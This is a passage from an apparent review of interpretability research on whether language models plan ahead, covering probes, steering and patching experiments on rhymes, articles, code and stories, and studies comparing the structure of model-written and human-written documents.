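Dong and colleagues also tracked two properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, throughout the response. The probes were accurate at the start, less so in the middle, and accurate again towards the end. They interpret this as the model starting with an overview, turning to local word choice, and then returning to the overall goal. But they trained these probes on hidden states over the prompt and applied them unchanged to later tokens, so accuracy would also drop if the model kept the same information but encoded it differently while writing. For the animal, the whole response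 was meant to be one sentence, so the dip isn't evidence about the middle of an essay.

Base models' estimates of the length of their own replies had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and fine-tuned models did only slightly better. Probes did much better than both. Dong and colleagues take this gap to mean that models plan more than they can report. The probes may also have done better because they learned from many examples of how long the model's replies turn out to be.

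### Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

Dong and colleagues define successful prediction as planning and leave open whether the hidden states influence the response. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animal in the earlier swap experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story, asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal, and kept the prompts that led to one of the four most common animals. Their probes largely reproduced Dong and colleagues' result. For Llama 3 8B, the only model in both studies, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer. Two of the Qwen3 models came close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

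Next, Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced its hidden states at the last token with those from the second prompt, in every layer at once. If the choice of animal were stored at that token, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases, although Llama 3 8B was affected more than the others.

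A probe can predict later text from a hidden state even if the model hasn't planned that text. If the prompt sets a story beside a pond, a frog is more likely to appear than a camel. The hidden state at the end of the prompt contains information about the pond, and the probe can learn which animals tend to appear in which settings. The model may select the word "frog" only when it reaches the noun, by attending to the pond again.

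The swap changed a single token and left the hidden states of the rest of the first prompt intact, so a choice of animal spread over several of those tokens would survive. Hanna and Ameisen still think planning is unlikely, because the words before the animal hardly prepare for it. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious, so even a stored choice of fox would fail their test for backward planning.

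Similarly, a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may mostly be detecting how hard the question is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes of hidden states with predictors that use only features of the prompt, such as its words and the question's category. The hidden states added at most about three percentage points when predicting correctness, which was within the noise. They added 7.4 points over the prompt's words when predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, so hidden states can reveal more about what a model will do than the prompt's wording does.

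### Why length is easy to predict

Length is the structural property with the most data, because companies that run language models can save computing power by grouping replies of similar length. Some length predictors built for this purpose don't use the model's hidden states. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) describes one that uses a separate small language model to estimate the length from the prompt alone.

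A probe can predict the length of a response partly because length depends a lot on the type of request. A question about a capital city usually gets a sentence, a recipe request gets a page, and an essay request gets several pages. A probe could learn these associations from hidden states that encode only "recipe" or "essay". It would then predict the length fairly well even if the model decided when to stop only as it approached the end.

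Hidden states seem to help beyond this. In *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them to predict output length, with an average error 55% lower than that of a widely used predictor that relies only on the prompt. The two predictors also differ in design and training, so the hidden states may not account for the whole improvement.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, they also measured, for comparison, how well simpler predictors do and how much response length varies when the same prompt is run repeatedly.

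| Prediction made before the first token | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same length for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Prompt length and word statistics | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the hidden states | 42.3 |
| Median length of nine other replies to the same prompt | 34.8 |

Simple features of the prompt were enough to achieve half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess. A predictor that made better use of the prompt might achieve more, since word statistics don't capture how many steps a problem needs. The last row is a rough lower bound on the error of any method that uses only the prompt, because random sampling alone makes the response length vary by about 35 tokens. This variation also means that the model can't have fixed the exact length in advance.

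Merzouk and colleagues also trained a probe to estimate, at every token, how much of the reply was left. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this did better than counting down from the initial estimate, so the hidden states gain information about length as the reply develops. When one model wrote "Wait", a word that often precedes a correction, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, compared with a slight fall at other tokens. The rise could reflect information in the hidden states that more work lay ahead, but the probe might simply have learned that "Wait" tends to come early in long replies.

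Adding or subtracting the probe's direction in the hidden states changed the average reply length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. This shows that the direction can affect length, though the researchers did not compare it with random directions. It does not show that the model relies on the direction when nobody interferes, so they avoid calling the estimate a plan. They also discarded replies that had not finished within 1,024 tokens, so their results don't cover anything as long as a 3,000-word report.

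The *LARFT* probe used 100 prompts from a benchmark of length instructions, with targets between 128 and 512 words. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the correlation between predicted and actual length was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10. The probe may only be detecting the length stated in the prompt.

The experimenters argue that predicting the actual length, rather than the requested one, shows that the probe isn't just detecting the instruction. But the two lengths are close whenever the model follows the instruction. Their best correlation came from a model they had trained to meet length targets, and following the instruction more closely could by itself produce that correlation.

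### Has anyone decoded an outline?

No published experiment appears to have recovered an ordered list of a document's sections from hidden states before the model wrote the document. Of the six properties that Dong and colleagues probed, the number of reasoning steps comes closest. It gives the number of parts but not their content or order, and it may reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than a plan, since harder maths problems generally need more steps whoever solves them.

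Pochinkov and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict a text's outline before the model writes it. A larger model summarised each text written by Llama 3.2 3B as an outline of up to five points. The researchers then trained a linear map to predict SONAR's numerical representation of that outline from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Another language model graded the outlines decoded from these predictions for subject, coverage, order and detail.

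The results were weak. Of the decoded outlines, 54% matched the real ones at least moderately in subject, and only 24% shared even minimal detail with them. For a text on student debt, the real outline covered rising college costs, types of loan, the consequences of debt, and then responsible borrowing. The decoded one began with "1st Grade School Expenditure" and ended by repeating "Increased Expenditure" more than a dozen times. For a text on the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis*, the decoded outline was about small dinosaurs.

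The prompts in this experiment generally contained a title and a vague list of topics, so even the matches in subject could come from the prompt. The decoder often missed the title and topics, although the model could attend to them throughout, so it would probably have missed a plan as well, even if the model had one. A five-point outline may be too much to recover from one token's hidden states with a linear map.

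Pochinkov and colleagues think this small model probably doesn't plan an outline, because the topic of each new paragraph could be read only at the break before it. But a model that stored an outline in its hidden states for the prompt and looked up one part at a time would produce the same pattern.

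## Changing a model's internal plan to see whether the text follows

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds in a hidden state, researchers have to change that state while the model is writing and check whether the later text changes as they would expect if the state held a plan. Such experiments have found plans for single words, sometimes a whole line of verse ahead. Researchers disagree about how common these plans are, and no published experiment appears to have tested a plan for a whole document.

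### Three ways to intervene

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a hidden state. Suppose a researcher wants to push a couplet from rhymes with "sick" towards rhymes with "pain". The researcher runs the model on many lines that end in each sound, saves the hidden state at the same point in every line, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$s = m\,(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}})$$

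Here $\bar{h}$ is an average hidden state and $m$ sets the strength of the push. The lines differ in subject and wording, but averaging cancels most of these differences, so $s$ mainly represents the change of rhyme. The researcher then adds $s$ to the hidden state at that point in a new "sick" line and lets the model continue. If the push is too strong, the model writes nonsense.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run of the same model. In one experiment, the model reads "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and the program saves the model's hidden state at "fear". The model then reads the same line with "fright" at the end, and the program replaces the hidden state at "fright" with the saved one. If the next line rhymes with "fear", the information that determined the rhyme was present at that token and layer. Hanna and Ameisen's story-animal swap also used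 patching.

Researchers use feature circuits to try to find out what the individual numbers in a hidden state mean, which neither of the previous methods requires them to know. They train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate one part of the model using a much larger set of numbers, nearly all of which are zero at any given token. Each number is a feature, which ideally responds to a single concept, such as rabbits. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They then calculate how strongly the features affect one another and the output, and draw the strongest links as a graph. The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Researchers test it by turning features up or down in the real model.

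If a researcher adds a representation of "green" to a hidden state and the model then writes a line that leads up to "green", this shows that the model can write towards a word represented there. To show that the model normally does this, the researcher has to suppress a representation that the model formed on its own.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues did both with the couplet that ends in "grab it" and "rabbit". They used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected it to use one pathway for the line's meaning and another for its rhyme, and to combine the two only at the last word.

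Instead, the circuit ran through the line break, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated those for "rabbit" and "habit". These later helped to produce the final word. The researchers then changed them in the model itself:

- With "rabbit" suppressed, the model ended the line in "habit" and changed the words before it. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was a powerful habit".
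- With "green" added, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.
- When the researchers made the change at other tokens instead of the line break, it had no effect.

The word "like" is the strongest evidence of backward planning. In the circuit, the "rabbit" features activated comparison features, which promote phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison from the line, so the representation of the last word also shaped the middle of the line.

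Lindsey and colleagues then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For instance, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The 70% figure is for words that the researchers planted. When the model was left to choose its own words, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan its rhymes. The published circuits are also selected successes, since the method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Anthropic estimates that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The couplet therefore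 shows that a language model can plan a line around its last word, but not how often models do so.

### The same couplet without a plan

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but their test found no sign of planning at any point in it, so a successful rhyme is not evidence of a plan. The components of the hidden states that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last position. Two groups of components fed into that choice, one for the sound and one for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The researchers hypothesize that these cues combined at the last moment, much as the Anthropic team had expected in Claude.

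The same model did show signs of planning when it wrote code. The researchers took the first 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version solved in a set of basic Python problems. By their criteria, the model planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The other 36 received neither label.

One exercise asks for a function that sorts a list of pairs by the second value in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the model's answer refers to that value as "[1]". When the model was about to write the comma after the name of the list, its hidden states already promoted the "1" that it would write eight tokens later. Suppressing the part of the hidden states that promoted the "1" led the model to close the bracket instead of writing the comma. The function ended there without the "1", and the program failed its tests.

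This result is less conclusive than it looks. Once the model has closed the bracket, it has nowhere to write the "1", so the missing "1" adds little evidence beyond the change in the next token. The prompt also asks for sorting by the "second value", and the component may encode that instruction rather than a token the model has chosen to write. The "can't say" label covers cases where the future token itself appears in the prompt, but not cases where the prompt only paraphrases it.

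They also tested the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which solved all 11 improvised exercises and 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one exercise it failed, which required a formula for a series of numbers, the hidden states promoted both the "2" of the correct formula and a minus sign from an incorrect one. Suppressing the minus sign led the model to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. However, the sample is small, and the planned exercises may simply have been harder.

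### Steering the rhyme at a single token

Maar and colleagues used steering vectors instead of feature circuits, since steering vectors take little enough compute to test on many models. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they used 85 first lines to compute the vectors and another 20 to test them. They added the vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model and pair of rhymes, they kept whichever token and layer worked best.

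Most models wrote the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed with an unaltered line. The clear exceptions were two small base models that rhymed poorly anyway. This result alone is weak evidence of planning, because the hidden state at the last word also encodes the word's sound. If steering replaces the sound of "wing" with that of "light", a model that looks up the rhyme only at the end of the second line will change its rhyme too.

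A further test checks whether the earlier words of the second line prepare for the rhyme:

1. The model writes a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the last word, along with the whole of the first line.
3. The model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with nothing to indicate a rhyme.
4. The researchers count how often the new last word has the original rhyme sound.

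If a model ignores the rhyme until the last word, the result should be close to chance, which the researchers estimated from how often other rhyme sounds came up. All the models did better than chance. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to the original one. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the sound of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Even without the first line, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" a likely ending.

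The subject of the first line might explain part of this, since a line about the night could lead to a second line about light whether or not the model is preparing a rhyme. But subject alone is unlikely to explain the steered results, because steering changed the rhyme while the first line stayed the same.

The preparation may not cover the whole line. Each layer's attention is split into parallel units called heads. In Gemma 2 9B, patching only two heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the next word in four couplets. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the choice of words only near the end of the second line. This late effect would be enough to set up "bathed in a golden light" without determining how the line begins.

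Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering at the end of the question changed both the noun and the article before it. They conclude that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism" in language models.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion from a similar task. They gave Qwen3 models unfinished sentences like the earlier one about an accountant and recorded whether the next token was the right article.

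| Qwen3 model | Sentences that need "a" | Sentences that need "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always "a" | Always "a" |
| 4 and 8 billion | Over 80% correct | Accuracy rises with size, but stays unreliable |
| 14 billion | Over 80% correct | Over 80% correct |

The results for "a" provide little evidence about planning, because "a" is much more common than "an" in English and a model can get those sentences right by always choosing it. To write "an", the model has to override that default.

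Not knowing the next word doesn't fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a related task, the prompt says that there were five dogs and four left, then ends with "Now there". The models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represent the coming noun before the model has written "a" or "an". When they set the "accountant" features to zero, the probability of "an" dropped in sentences the model had previously completed correctly. When they multiplied such features by five in sentences the model had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Zeroing or multiplying the noun features had little effect on sentences that need "a".

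There are two other possible explanations. First, the "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. But when the researchers froze all the other features, the effect became much weaker, so most of it seems to pass through intermediate features that promote the article. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit that spans two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen point out that this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", for which they also found planning features.

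The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. Hanna and Ameisen call planning in the mid-sized models "nascent" because these models have the parts of the mechanism but don't reliably activate them.

Even smaller models can use an expected noun to choose an article under favourable conditions. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* reports experiments on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Just before the article, the experimenters changed the part of the hidden state that represents whether the word expected after the article starts with a vowel sound. At the most effective layers, this reversed 84% to 90% of the choices between "a" and "an".

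These results need not conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's. The experimenters kept only Wikipedia passages in which the model had correctly predicted both the article and the word after it, so they left out the failures that Hanna and Ameisen counted. The intervention also worked best in late layers, close to the output, so part of its effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards one article rather than from changing its prediction of the noun.

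### Couplets and stories in Qwen3

A model has more opportunity to plan ahead when writing a line of verse than when choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen collected the first lines of 985 couplets on 43 topics and had the Qwen3 models write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that share only a vowel sound count as rhymes.

The larger models prepared little for the rhyme when they started the second line and handled it mostly near the end. Features that respond to the approaching end of a line then became active and directed attention back to the last word of the first line. This brought the rhyme sound into the current hidden states, and the model produced a word to match.

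To test whether the rhyme also influenced earlier words, the researchers turned down the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and turned up those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then showed forward planning by writing the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words between the end of the first line and the rhyme also changed.

But those changes didn't make the new rhyme more natural. The researchers took the original second line and the one written under steering, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the words in the second version had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often there, but it produced it about equally often for both. Without steering, the model completed the second version with the *original* rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The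 larger models showed slight signs of preparation, but these were far weaker than what Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude.

A few couplets did contain a feature that promoted one specific word before the model reached it, such as "night" shortly before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested these features outside poetry by activating them while models continued 100 passages from *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories. The models often wrote the promoted word, and the larger ones more often put it in a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream".

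This extends the evidence to prose, but only to the planning of phrases. Few of the continuations contained the word, prepared for it and made sense, and the results depended heavily on steering strength. The features also came from a small minority of couplets, so the experiment can't show how often the models plan phrases in ordinary writing.

### Where the rhyme information is

In Claude, changing the model's internal state at the line break could change the rhyme. The line break comes after the rhyme word and adds no sound of its own, so the model must have moved or computed any information about the next rhyme that is found there. At the rhyme word, the same information may be no more than the model's reading of that word.

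Ma and Rui tested both positions in 14 open models. For five pairs of prompts, they patched in the hidden states from a line with a different rhyme and counted how often the model adopted that rhyme. The table gives the results of patching every layer at once in some of the larger models.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
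| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the nine models left out of the table got above 7% at the line break either. Only Gemma 3 27B seems to move the rhyme information there and use it. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word stopped affecting the rhyme around layer 30 of 62, just as the line break began to affect it. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching what they carried produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

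The experiment also shows that probes can be misleading. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes could predict the upcoming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but replacing that hidden state had almost no effect on the rhyme the models wrote. These models apparently attend to the earlier rhyme word itself when they need it.

They may still plan, since the hidden state at the rhyme word could also guide the choice of earlier words in the second line. The result for Gemma 3 27B doesn't establish backward planning either, because Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes and did not test whether the words before them changed to fit the new rhyme. The 63% figure is also uncertain because it comes from five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%.

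Other teams' results fit this pattern. Steering at the line break had a strong effect in only two of the models that Maar and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 27B and the older Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not include. Jacopin found no rhyme plan at the line break in four small models. All these teams worked with couplets, however, and a model that doesn't use the line break to plan a rhyme might still use paragraph breaks to plan prose.

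### Why planning looks universal to one team and nascent to another

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while Hanna and Ameisen find it nascent even at 14 billion parameters. Both teams tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't explain much of the disagreement. It comes more from what each team measured and how much each required to call something planning.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
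|---|---|---|
| What the model must plan | A property of a later word, such as its rhyme sound, or an answer | A specific later word or concept |
| What the intervention changes | The hidden state, using an average difference | Selected features |
| Test of preparation in couplets | Does the line lead to its rhyme more often than chance? | Does a steered line lead to the new rhyme more often than the original line does? |
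| Test with articles | Does steering shift the balance between "a" and "an"? | Does the model choose "an" correctly without help? |

The tests of "a" and "an" show most clearly how both conclusions can hold. A small model might write "an" slightly more often when steered towards "eye", but without steering still choose the wrong article in most sentences that need "an". It would then pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen found planning features in models that performed poorly. Maar and colleagues report that planning is weaker in smaller models, and describe their findings as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's.

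The results on couplets are harder to reconcile. Beating chance is easier than favouring the new rhyme over the original one, but the methods may matter too. A steering vector includes everything that differs on average between two sets of lines. Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features with an automatic rule that they say misses many of them, so their steering may have been too weak to reshape the line. They also kept steering while the model completed the line, which could have hidden a small benefit from the earlier words.

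"Universal" is therefore a reasonable description if it means that every model tested showed some measurable preparation for a later word, but not if it suggests that models plan every line they write. Maar and colleagues measured averages over 1,000 couplets, so a model could beat chance by preparing for some rhymes and improvising the rest. Nainani and colleagues found this kind of mixture in code, where the same model planned some programs and improvised others, with no clear pattern to which ones it planned.

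### Longer texts and stronger models

The longest span with good evidence of both forward and backward planning is about one line, and a 3,000-word report is several hundred times longer than that. In the rabbit couplet, the model formed the plan at the line break and wrote the planned word at the end of the next line. The span in the sorting program is similar, at eight tokens. Evidence for a longer span in another of Nainani and colleagues' programs is weaker. They traced a later "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt, but they made that change in the first layer, so it may have altered how the model read the request rather than its plan for the answer.

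Researchers can steer longer texts, but this doesn't necessarily involve a plan. As described earlier, Merzouk and colleagues used steering to change the average length of answers to maths problems. Only one of the three layers they tried gave steady control over length. At another, steering meant to lengthen the answers shortened them. They didn't check whether the steered answers were still correct, or how the extra length was spread across the steps.

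The experiment that came closest to testing document structure used whole stories. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model divided the stories into about 23,000 main events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind or feelings, the relations between characters, or the outside world. An event could have more than one label.

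At the end of each event, probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type is. The researchers also trained predictors on numerical summaries of the text alone, to check whether the hidden states held more information about upcoming events than the story so far. The probes clearly outperformed these predictors only for the next event, so their predictions of later events need not reflect a plan.

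They then added a direction to the hidden states of OLMo 3.1 32B. A probe had used this direction to predict that the next event would be social, meaning that it would change relations between characters. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. The highest strength produced larger changes, but it made some stories repetitive, and 7 of 100 contained no main events. The method failed in Gemma 4 31B, where adding and subtracting the direction both reduced the share of social events and much of the text became incoherent, even though the probes had worked at least as well on that model.

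The researchers applied the push at the end of the prompt and at every token after it, so it could have worked by making social events more likely at each step, without any plan for the whole story. Jung and colleagues also say the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this direction when nobody interferes. A better test of planning would be to change the hidden states only once, before the story begins or at a break between events, and then check whether the ending changed and whether the events leading up to it changed to fit.

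There is also little evidence from the most capable models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial model in these rhyme, article and code experiments, and it is now two years old. In Qwen3, planning grew stronger with size. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning, because the model has to continue from its own poor choices instead of text people wrote. Today's frontier models might therefore plan further ahead than any model tested here. But size alone does not reliably predict planning, since a model with 27 billion parameters used the line break and one with 70 billion barely used it.

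## The structure of documents written without a requested plan

Experiments on models' hidden states have found plans that reach about a line ahead. Researchers study structure over hundreds of words by comparing finished texts, which also works for commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't read. A planned order should depend on the argument, whereas a template's order should stay the same when the topic changes. Models reuse structures more than human writers do, so templates probably account for much of the order in model-written texts. A model could still plan within a template, but finished texts alone can't show whether it does.

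### Texts as answers to questions

Two obituaries can share a structure without sharing many words. One might describe a childhood in Lagos and a chess title, and the other a childhood in Oslo and the founding of a bank. Both answer the same questions in the same order, first where the person grew up and then what they achieved. *QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of this kind of similarity, based on a linguistic theory that treats each stretch of text as the answer to an implicit question, known as a question under discussion.

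To compare two documents, GPT-4o first divides each one into segments with a single topic and strips out names, places and other details. It then writes one or two general questions for each segment, such as "What legacy did the individual leave behind?", and looks for sentences in the other document that answer them. The similarity of segment $i$ in document $S$ to segment $j$ in document $T$ is

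$$\text{sim}(S_i \to T_j) = \frac{1}{|Q_i|} \sum_{q \in Q_i} \frac{|A_q \cap T_j|}{|A_q|}$$

where $Q_i$ is the set of questions from segment $i$ and $A_q$ is the set of sentences in $T$ that answer question $q$. If four sentences answer a question and three of them are in segment $j$, that question contributes 0.75. The final score combines both directions and is low if either one is low.

Three commercial models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote 90 obituaries, stories and blog posts. The researchers compared them with ten human texts, which were obituaries from the *New York Times* and stories from Reddit. The models' obituaries of different people were more alike in structure than the human ones, even when two different models had written them.

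Namuduri and colleagues also counted runs of consecutive segments in one document that matched consecutive segments in another, in the same order. Documents by two different models shared 0.8 to 1.2 runs of two segments per pair, while documents by a model and a human writer shared 0.3 to 0.9. Runs of four segments were rare even between models, at about 0.1 per pair. The models' texts averaged about six segments, so they mostly shared short sequences and seldom a whole outline.

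In one story prompt, the narrator is the head of NASA and must explain to the incoming president why the Earth's flatness is a secret. Gemini and GPT-4o both wrote a tense private briefing in which the president learns the secret, asks about the reasons and is left with the burden of keeping it. Gemini wrote much the same story when the secret was that the Sun goes round the Earth. The prompt suggests a briefing and some reasons, so those parts are weak evidence of a template. But a human writer given the flat-Earth prompt wrote about a prank that NASA administrators had played on new presidents for decades, so the prompt didn't require the models' plot.

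The comparison with human writers is less reliable than the comparison between models. Ten texts is a small sample, and the human texts averaged 1,216 words, while the models' averaged 455. In a longer text, the answer to a question can spread over more segments, which lowers the score of each pair. The measure is also noisy, as its matches agreed only modestly with those of linguistics students (F1 of 0.38), although counting shared words did worse (0.30).

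### The order of an argument

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison with human writers. It uses 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates, with a median length of about 350 words, and 448 longer responses from 61 *Boston Review* forums, with a median of about 1,150 words. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 wrote essays on the same questions. Another model then labelled each paragraph by its role, such as thesis, support, rebuttal, concession or proposal.

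The models opened with a thesis, moved on to support and ended with a proposal more often than human writers did. Human writers used more varied structures and spent longer developing their support. The table shows how often a paragraph in one role was followed by a paragraph in another.

| Transition | *Times*, human | *Times*, models | *Boston Review*, human | *Boston Review*, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
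| Support to more support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| Support to proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
| Rebuttal to proposal | 18.2% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Rebuttal to more rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |

However, the models' arc is a strong tendency in short essays rather than a fixed pattern, and it changes with the length and setting of the piece. The models extended a rebuttal less often than human writers in the *Times* debates, but more often in the *Boston Review*. The exact sequence of thesis, support and proposal made up 5.8% of runs of three paragraphs in the models' *Times* essays, compared with 1.6% in the human ones. An essay of six paragraphs contains four such runs, so if all the essays were that long, the sequence would appear in just under a quarter of the models' essays. In the *Boston Review*, the sequence was very rare for both groups.

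Kim and colleagues also tried to break the pattern with two other prompts. In one, they asked a model for a set of essays that varied as widely as possible in positions, reasons and order of argument. In the other, they gave the model the background, main claim and tone of one of the human writers and asked for an essay from that person's point of view.

The diversity prompt changed what the models argued. Under the plain prompt, only 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique within a *Times* debate, compared with 65.3% of the human ones. When a model wrote a deliberately diverse set, between 45% and 82% of its main arguments were unique within that set. (The first figure compares one typical argument from each of the five models, and the second compares a single model's essays with one another, so they only roughly indicate the size of the change.)

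The structure changed much less. With both prompts, the essays opened with a thesis slightly less often but otherwise stayed close to the usual arc. About 90% of their paragraphs still advanced by claims and reasons rather than explanation, narrative or description, compared with 71.5% for human writers.

A template would produce an order that stays the same when the verdict changes, but these labels are too coarse to rule out a plan. Suppose one essay on the sea wall gives the cost first and then the damage to the beach, because its proposal is a cheaper scheme that also saves the beach. A second essay gives two unrelated reasons before its proposal. Both get the labels "support, support, proposal", although only the first has an order that suits its argument.

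The experiment has other limits:

- All five models ran with their reasoning switched on, so the essays are examples of thinking mode and may follow a written plan.
- The model that labelled the paragraphs gave exactly the same roles as the researchers' agreed labels only 51.3% of the time. Two of the researchers, labelling independently, agreed with each other 54.2% of the time.
- The prompts told the models to engage directly with the issue, which may have encouraged them to open with a thesis.
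- The human essays came from hundreds of people, and the models' essays came from five models. One columnist who wrote on all 195 questions might also reuse a favourite structure.

Some of the regularity in models' essays comes from the genre. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compares argumentative essays by two groups of human writers with essays by language models. About 67% of the essays from one human group and 69% from the other ended in a neat resolution, compared with 76% of the models' essays, but the differences were not statistically significant. However, the models spread their rhetorical devices more evenly through the text, and this distribution varied less from one essay to the next.

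The models' stories are also alike, even though fiction gives a writer more freedom. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared the plots of stories by ten models with those of human stories written for the same kind of prompt. The models' stories were consistently more similar to one another than the human stories were. Telling a model what to avoid, or making its choice of tokens more random, did little to change this.

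### Rhetorical trees

The comparisons so far treat a document as a sequence of parts. Rhetorical Structure Theory, which linguists developed in the 1980s, treats it as a tree that shows how each part supports another. As *Disco-RAG* (2026) explains, many of the relations link a nucleus, which carries the main point, to a satellite, which adds to it. Here is a tree for one sentence from the sea-wall report:

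- The town should not raise the wall
  - because the work would cost nine years of its budget (Cause)
    - according to the county engineer (Attribution)

The source supports the reason, which in turn supports the main claim. If the sentence gave two separate reasons and no source, both would attach directly to the main claim, and the tree would be flatter. In a whole document, the same kinds of relations link sentences, paragraphs and sections.

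*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used a program to draw such trees for human and machine texts, including news, essays and scientific writing. The human texts contained relatively more Attribution relations, which give sources, and Temporal relations, which place events in time, while the models' texts contained more Elaboration and Cause relations. The researchers conclude that human writers build deeper hierarchies and that models produce "flatter" structures.

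That conclusion goes further than its evidence, which shows how often each relation occurs but not how deep the trees are. A chain of elaborations can be very deep, with each sentence adding detail to the one before. The different mix of relations is still informative because it persists when a text is reworded. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions of each relation, human texts scored 0.92 against versions that a model had polished, but 0.84 against texts that a model had generated. Machine texts scored 0.95 against versions edited to sound human. The mix therefore depends more on whether a human or a model composed the text than on later edits to the wording.

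### Anchor spans and the "implicit blueprint"

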